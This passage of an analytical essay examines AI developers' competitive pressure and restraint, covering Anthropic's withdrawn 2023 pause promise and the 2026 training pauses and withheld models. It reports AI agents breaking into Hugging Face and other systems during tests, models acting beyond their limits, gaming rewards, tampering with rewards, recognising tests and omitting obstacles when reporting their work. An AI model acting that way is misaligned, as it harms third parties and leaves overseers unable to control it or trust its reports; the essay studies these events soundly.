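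That last problem may be worse for AI. Korzekwa points out that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. When He Jiankui broke the restraint on germline editing, he affected three children, and the world could carry on much as before. The same degree of restraint that worked for germline editing or nuclear power could still be too little for AI.

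Software is also easier to copy and hide than a reactor. Anyone who obtains a finished model's files can easily duplicate them, and outsiders may find it hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine. Supporters of restraint answer that building a frontier model still takes a huge number of specialised chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith notes that these chips come from a very specific supply chain, which governments could use to limit development. He wrote the paper in a personal capacity after joining Anthropic. He also worries about secret violations and about research into better algorithms, which is hard to monitor. Controlling chips therefore helps most before anyone has built the dangerous model, and much less once its files have leaked.

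Grace has a different answer to the claim that AI is too valuable to give up. If a system is likely to kill the people who build it, it isn't valuable to them, however much money it could make. Her essay illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, but if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 10 instead. If neither builds, both get 0. The expected payoffs are:

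- build while the other doesn't: 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*
- build while the other also builds: −1 − 10*p*
- don't build while the other does: −10

If *p* is below 0.45, each player does better by building, no matter what the other does. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each does best by copying the other, and above 0.9 neither should build. Grace uses the example of *p* = 0.5 to show that developers may not be in an arms race even if the danger is far from certain.

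But with her payoffs, the 5–10% risk that the median AI researcher gives in surveys is well inside the range where both players build. She says that the numbers are made up and that extinction is much worse than losing 10. At a *p* of 0.1, a player whose rival holds back does better to hold back too only if it would lose more than 80 in a disaster, which is eight times the prize. Developers who care enough about survival may well meet that condition, but for those who think the risk is 1%, the loss would have to be more than 890. Her answer is therefore strong only when developers believe the danger is high.

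Restraint may be worthwhile even if it doesn't last. Grace thinks people worried about AI too often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Carlsmith doubts that countries could stop most AI development for decades, but he thinks even a limited or temporary slowdown could significantly improve safety. The 35-year gap in American reactor construction was far longer than the one-year delay that considerably lowers the risk in Gan's model. But American power companies could burn coal and gas during that gap, while an AI developer may have no comparable substitute to sell.

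## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models whenever its safeguards weren't ready for them. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, mainly on the grounds that other developers might not stop. This is the most direct case of a developer loosening a safety commitment while citing its competitors. It bears on premise 4 (a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't) and on the part of premise 5 about voluntary commitments.

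### The promise

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It placed its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but wasn't reliable enough to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help, or if it substantially raised the risk that somebody could deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

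Each level required safeguards at two stages. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's files. Before Anthropic released the model, leading experts had to try and fail to get it to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models were about to outgrow its safeguards, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that Anthropic was acting unilaterally.

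In its 2023 policy, Anthropic ruled out using rivals as an excuse. It wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was that Anthropic could loosen its rules, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

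Anthropic's board could change the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. No court or regulator could enforce the promise.

### How the promise changed

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. It also extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to work out the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

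Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the pause. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was in place. But by then a footnote also covered rivals. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger in that situation. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

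Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and contains no general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for all developers. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. The remaining promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing.

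| Version | When Anthropic promised to hold back | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards weren't ready | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Whenever safeguards weren't ready | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival lacked safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only if it was clearly ahead, or if all its closest rivals were careful | Decides whether the promise applies at all |

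The new promises concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". If instead it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

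These conditions leave a large gap. Suppose three companies have highly capable models, and two are careful while the third isn't. If the two careful companies both follow Anthropic's rules, neither promise applies to them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is only slightly ahead, or can't tell what its rivals have built. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as above a danger threshold unless it could show otherwise, whereas under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer has to keep its promise to delay if it doesn't know enough about its rivals.

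The safeguards also changed. In 2025 Anthropic expected that a model able to help expert teams develop new biological weapons would need ASL-4 protection. In version 3.0 it commits only to protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for such a model, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger protection that would stop even well-funded attackers.

### What replaced it

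Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It grades its own progress and describes the goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments. Some of the goals have produced real work. One was to find weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Other goals were easier, such as launching a set of research projects, which Anthropic counted as achieved in April. Better testing of the filters is useful, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop if a model fails.

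Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they do have it, the report rates Anthropic as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Outsiders can dispute specific estimates like these more easily than a general assurance that the risks are acceptable.

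Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no promise applies. Another April revision allowed the trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The July version guarantees the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, while earlier versions had promised them to all regular staff. None of these revisions restored the original promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomes Anthropic's honesty about the change but thinks it broke its word, and in a second post calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

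### Similar clauses at other companies

Other developers have also let a rival's conduct affect their safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

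The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every developer adopts them, and says that DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what others do. Meta's framework of the same month had a subtler version of this condition. Meta would stop development if a model would *uniquely* enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, but a model might not meet that test if a rival's model already made the attack possible. Anthropic had rejected this kind of reasoning in 2023.

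OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of these, but a rule to stay safer than the least careful rival sets a low standard. If that rival has almost no safeguards, the others can weaken theirs considerably and still follow the rule.

All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the amount that one developer adds to a danger that already exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they create a risk of 9.6%. If one stopped, the risk would still be 7.8%, so each can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without it. All five can use this argument to continue, although together they are responsible for the whole risk. These clauses write the hazard externality of premise 3 into company policy. Anthropic at least requires itself to report the total risk as well as its own share.

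No developer appears to have announced that it was using one of these clauses. OpenAI promised to say so publicly if it did, but DeepMind and Meta made no such promise, so outsiders might not know if either used one. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 and again in July that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

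Anthropic explains the change by describing safety as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events, and the world might end up less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked in the old policy and fix what hadn't. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* adds that Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

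Thezvi's main complaint is that people had made decisions based on the old promise. He argues that by breaking it, Anthropic made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another later, and that other companies will ask why they should promise what Anthropic couldn't. He also cites Peter Wildeford, another commentator, who thinks voluntary self-regulation will largely have failed if Anthropic, even while it is ahead, doesn't follow its own recommendations for the industry.

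On the other side, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. According to thezvi's account, Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012 and later joined Anthropic, advocated the change because he considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

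The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because GovAI's defence works only if Anthropic would have broken the promise when it mattered. If so, the critics are right that nobody should have relied on it.

Besides competition, Anthropic's trouble measuring its models against its thresholds could also explain the withdrawal. In 2024 it admitted that it couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a dangerous level, although the original policy had called for a sixfold safety margin. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

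The threshold for faster AI research has been especially hard to pin down:

- In 2025, AI development would cross it if a year's growth in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) matched two average years, or roughly a thousandfold increase.
- In version 3.0, a model would cross it by being able to compress two years of general AI progress into one.
- By July 2026, either Anthropic's models had to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress had to double in speed for reasons that plausibly included automated research.

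The July version also specifies that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing down, however much they contribute. In that version, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has proven difficult to put into practice.

The measurement problem was real, and it explains why Anthropic replaced fixed tests with written arguments about safety. It doesn't explain the condition about a significant lead, because a danger is just as hard to measure when a rival is close behind as when the rival is far behind. If measurement had been the only problem, Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever it couldn't make a strong argument that a model was safe.

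The lack of regulation is a better explanation, but it isn't really an alternative to competition. Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead to industry standards and laws, and to some extent it did. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and says these helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But none of this ensured that every frontier developer would stop at the same point, which matters to a company considering a pause mainly because its rivals could continue.

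Anthropic may also sincerely believe that a careful leader is better than a careless one. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many developers can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it. On this view, Anthropic should stay at the frontier for the sake of safety rather than profit. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits this motive, but a company that cared only about money could also make that promise fairly easily, since a company far ahead loses the least by waiting.

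It is also unclear whether a pause by one careful developer would make the world less safe. In Gan's model, a catastrophe became less likely when one laboratory nearly stopped its capability research, mostly because this removed the danger from its own systems. Anthropic's argument fits better with models in which the danger comes from whichever system is most advanced. Even then, the argument holds only if Anthropic does some good by staying in the race, for example by producing safety research that rivals adopt. If every developer considers itself the careful one, they all have the same reason to keep going.

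The old promise may also have been about to become harder to keep. Version 2.2 required security against theft by hostile states before Anthropic could train models that dramatically sped up AI research. In version 3.0, Anthropic lists security against the best-equipped attackers as something to explore through "moonshot" research, which suggests that it didn't yet know how to achieve it. If its models were getting close to that threshold, keeping the promise might have meant a long pause. A company with no competitors would also want to avoid such a pause, though it wouldn't risk losing customers to rivals.

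On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to loosen its restrictions on military use. The coincidence probably matters little, because that dispute was about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Anthropic covers in a separate usage policy.

The documents suggest that much of the rewrite was due to measurement problems, and that the conditions on pausing were due to competition and the lack of a common rule. They can't establish whether Anthropic feared losing money or losing influence, but this makes little difference to premise 4, because competitive pressure includes the loss of strategic position.

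### What this means for premise 4

Anthropic changed its rules before any rival had forced it to. This is good evidence that just expecting to fall behind can weaken a developer's commitments. It is also strong evidence for premise 5 as it applies to voluntary promises, because Anthropic had done more than most to promote them.

Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise is weak evidence that a developer that holds back loses out. Anthropic isn't known to have halted development under the promise, so there are no resulting losses of customers or researchers to measure. It predicted that it would fall behind if it paused alone, but a company that wants to continue has an interest in predicting that.

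Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections when it weakened its promise, and it paused some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026 although its policy no longer promised a general pause. The change mainly left other people unable to predict what Anthropic would do if a pause became costly, which is different from releasing a dangerous model.

In principle, a conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one because it gives a rival a reason to hold back too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But this requires that the rival can tell what would satisfy the condition and that Anthropic can tell whether the rival has met it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply, and it has promised nothing for those cases.

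Anthropic may soon have to apply the condition about a lead. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item, relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before selling shares to the public. If that part is the threshold for automated research, Anthropic will have to decide whether its lead is significant just as it gains shareholders who would lose money from a delay.

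## Models held back or delayed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. Over the next nine months, both it and OpenAI still suspended some of their training, kept some models from the public and restricted what customers could do with others. The two companies were competing for the same customers throughout, so this is the best evidence that developers sometimes give up capability under competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence against premise 4 (that a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't), because that also depends on how much they lost by holding back.

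| Date in 2026 | What the developer held back | Trigger | Duration | What it released instead | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | About two months, until a public model with safeguards | The same model, to selected organisations | OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra similarly in September |
| April | Anthropic: changes to training tasks, and most new product features | Flawed tasks and growing security risks | About a month for the tasks, until early summer for most teams | Existing products stayed on sale | Not known |
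| July–August | OpenAI: training of its latest models | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Existing products stayed on sale | Anthropic found incidents of its own and paused some work |
| August | Anthropic: cyber evaluations and riskier training tasks | Incidents during outside tests | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September | OpenAI also had training on hold |
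| August–September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, then its advanced cyber functions | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | Under four weeks from the warning to release, longer for the cyber functions | Astra with restrictions, from 3 September | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then GPT-6.1 Sol | Not known |
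| Late September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety tests | No release, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | GPT-6.1 Sol | Anthropic had Fable 5.2 out by mid-November |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and said it had contacted law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. In August, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about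 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was already selling. It later deactivated the research model, according to Fortune (2026). In its incident report, OpenAI describes unexpected activity by agents in May and an outage they caused in early July, and admits that it could have responded sooner to early signals. It resumed testing after the outage, and the breach followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI may have continued testing because it was in a hurry or because it misread the signs.

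After the break-in, OpenAI stopped all research in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, then restarted it piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

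OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI reported separate incidents with its models in tests run by the AI Security Institute and by the security firm Irregular.

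Because both companies paused at about the same time, the events of August don't show what happens to a developer that holds back alone.

### Models that only some customers could use

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, which has filters against prohibited cyber work. Anthropic limits Mythos 5, a companion model without those filters, to partners and testers. It could therefore sell a very capable model to everybody while withholding from most customers the functions most useful to attackers.

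OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, at first only to businesses. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this approach to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work. It warned other customers that its safety checks might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated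 to security.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. If so, a voluntary rule may have influenced the decision to slow Astra, which would count against premise 5 (that no rule, liability or agreement changes this). But OpenAI had other reasons to slow down after the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the pause rule might be changed or dropped.

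### The September pause and the shelved flagship

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents attack its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and restarted training on 1 October with no internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review. OpenAI told them it had repaired the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

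OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A rival that wanted to match the length of OpenAI's pause would have had to wait three weeks for this announcement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing without a contract depends on firms seeing each other's moves quickly.

The pause didn't stop OpenAI from releasing models it had already trained. OpenAI's release list dates GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. GPT-6.1 Sol came out just as the company was giving up the more powerful GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that Astra had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said Astra fell short at "staying within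 scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done.

OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. A developer with a second model this good gives up much less by holding back its best one. But the second model isn't necessarily a limited system. In the next generation, both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In one of OpenAI's tests with recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

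OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, and seven weeks later released GPT-6.2 Astra with a related fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released the models before it could explain this, and according to Infobae it was still investigating the cause. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra and not the shelved model, GPT-6.2 may still have been a real improvement on GPT-6.1.

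### More useful and harder to contain

The incidents of 2026 support premise 2 (that the more profitable systems are more dangerous), at least for agents. In July, OpenAI described a model that could pursue a goal through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its limits. In one test, it also devised a technique for training language models. Customers who want an agent to finish long, difficult jobs are paying for this persistence.

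More capable models weren't always harder to contain, though. OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, whereas the more capable Astra never did. But thezvi notes that Astra was already good at recognising tests, so it might behave worse in real use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.

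An experiment by Anthropic suggests that faulty training contributes a lot to this kind of behaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own rewards. The model didn't behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

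Anthropic had already spent about a month in the spring repairing such environments. It froze all changes to the ones in use, flagged more than 10% for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned the flagged ones to use only after fixing them. A model learns little of use from a broken task, so some of this safety work probably also improved the product. If so, Anthropic gave up less progress for safety than the time spent suggests.

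### Caution before harm and after it

Developers mostly restricted releases before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of what it could do. OpenAI slowed Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, after its own evaluations, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests. Because the break-in was recent, it is hard to say how careful OpenAI would have been with either model without it.

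Most of the pauses in training and testing came after an incident. One likely reason is that the companies checked models for release more thoroughly than they monitored models still in development. Before the break-in, OpenAI didn't monitor every training run and evaluation in which a model could use tools. Anthropic's security work in the spring left a similar gap in the monitoring of evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. These gaps matter to the argument because a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe before its developer decides whether to sell it.

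Anthropic did act early in some cases. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, before any of the reported break-ins, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers to safeguards and security, and paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Moving 150 engineers off new products was a substantial sacrifice in a close race, unlike losing three days of training.

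These measures permanently removed very little capability. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra and the research model from the Hugging Face attack, but customers had a stronger Astra by November. The other measures delayed work by days or weeks, or limited what ordinary customers could do.

### Why the companies held back

Anthropic and OpenAI describe safety as their motive, but the measures are consistent with both safety and ordinary self-interest. Anthropic moved towards security in April, when it judged Mythos valuable enough to attract well-equipped thieves. Its own models might also attack its systems from inside. A company that spends money to prevent theft or such attacks is protecting itself as well as the public, so premise 3 (that most of the harm falls on others) is weaker here than for a catastrophe in the distant future.

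The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim that had already gone to law enforcement. The victim's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any company in that position would want to avoid another incident, whether or not it was worried about human extinction.

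OpenAI gave differing accounts of its motives on 18 August. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quoted its head of research, Mia Glaese, as saying that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a similar incident. Both statements may be partly true, since the company was also worried about Astra.

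Reputation also gives companies a reason to hold models back. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that withholding a model from the public serves Anthropic's "safety first" image and keeps independent experts from checking the company's claims about the model. Another expert quoted with her considers those claims substantial. OpenAI used safety in its marketing too. Five days after Astra's release began, OpenAI's finance chief called the model "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model" in Friar (2026), *The Work Now Within Reach*.

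GPT-6.1 Astra would also have been a flawed product, because an agent that exceeds its instructions or gives a misleading account of its work is a nuisance to a bank or a law firm. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to hold it back, as would the maker of Carlsmith's cleaning robot that kills the cat. A developer would find it harder to hold back a model that customers liked but that posed a serious risk to other people. Mythos Preview comes closest to this case, because its skill at finding flaws was useful to customers but dangerous to everyone else.

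### What holding back cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety. These costs could fall with practice, as they did for Anthropic's filters against misuse.

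No public figures show how many customers or how much revenue either company lost by holding back. When Astra came out, Constellation Research observed in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals and the makers of freely downloadable models. Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged the same for Astra as Anthropic did for Fable 5 and 5.1, so customers had a close alternative.

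By November, OpenAI was again claiming to be ahead. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a benchmark of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. It was also priced 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae points out that OpenAI's comparisons come from its own tests, so they don't show conclusively which model was better. But they make it unlikely that the pauses had put OpenAI far behind.

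Investors' behaviour is harder to interpret. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and Bloomberg reported in late September that the company was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In November it was raising money at $1.25 trillion and had postponed its public offering until the following year. Its valuation may therefore have fallen by about a tenth since September, although the two figures may have been calculated differently. Any fall could reflect the incidents themselves, doubts about revenue or the state of the markets as easily as the pauses.

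A pause in training also takes time to affect sales. Customers keep using the existing models and notice only if the next one is late. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 had been released in October as planned, customers would have had an improved model several weeks earlier. By contrast, when Waymo paused freeway driving, it had to take its cars off freeways immediately.

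### Weak pressure or short pauses

One interpretation is that competitive pressure is weaker than the argument assumes. OpenAI gave up a flagship model and weeks of training during a close race, and seems to have remained competitive. Anthropic moved many of its engineers off new products and was still about to sell shares to the public in November. If competition always prevented developers from holding back, neither company should have been able to do so.

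The opposite interpretation is that strong competitive pressure kept the pauses short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and 23 days later a research model reached the internet. The next pause lasted 11 days. Each time, OpenAI restarted after meeting requirements it had set itself. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's share sale, while still investigating one of the model's faults. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company under pressure would probably behave this way.

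Gan's model helps explain why short pauses are compatible with a race. With the baseline numbers, one of three racing laboratories would accept a two-week delay in return for a hazard reduction of about 1.3%. Repairing a newly discovered serious weakness could plausibly achieve that much, and would also help the laboratory avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. After the obvious repairs, another month of waiting removes less risk but does about as much damage to the laboratory's position in the race. A competing developer would therefore pause briefly after an incident and resume long before it had solved the harder problem of making its models trustworthy. The pauses of 2026 fit this pattern well. They rule out the most extreme version of premise 4, in which developers cannot accept even a few weeks' delay, but they provide very little evidence about whether developers would accept the delays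 of a year or more that made a large difference in Gan's model.

The restrictions on cyber functions are better evidence that pressure can be resisted, because they had no fixed end and OpenAI made them stricter over time. In November it tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2, and acknowledged that this hindered some legitimate research and made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at the time, but Anthropic restricted cyber work too, so customers who wanted fewer limits couldn't simply switch. A harder test would come if another developer sold an equally capable model without those limits.

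## Attempts to slow down together

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to pause in 2026 and when to resume. From July, people at both companies also called for developers to slow down together. These calls bear on premise 5 (that no rule, liability or agreement changes this), because an agreement binding every developer could in theory remove the pressure to race. Nobody had reached such an agreement by early December.

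| Attempt | What it asks for | Whom it binds | Who would notice a breach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, 28 July | US support for building the tools to slow AI development | Nobody | There is nothing to breach | OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it |
| Amodei's three steps, 12 September | Outside evaluators, then limits in democracies, then a global agreement | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise, for the first step only | The evaluators | Evaluators had partial access, and no common limits existed |
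| US–China dialogue, 25 September | Talks on AI and a channel for incidents | Neither government | Nobody, as far as is known | No sign of the exchange due by November |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Internal controls and outside audits | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors and board committees | No limit on speed and no penalties |

### The letter and the three steps

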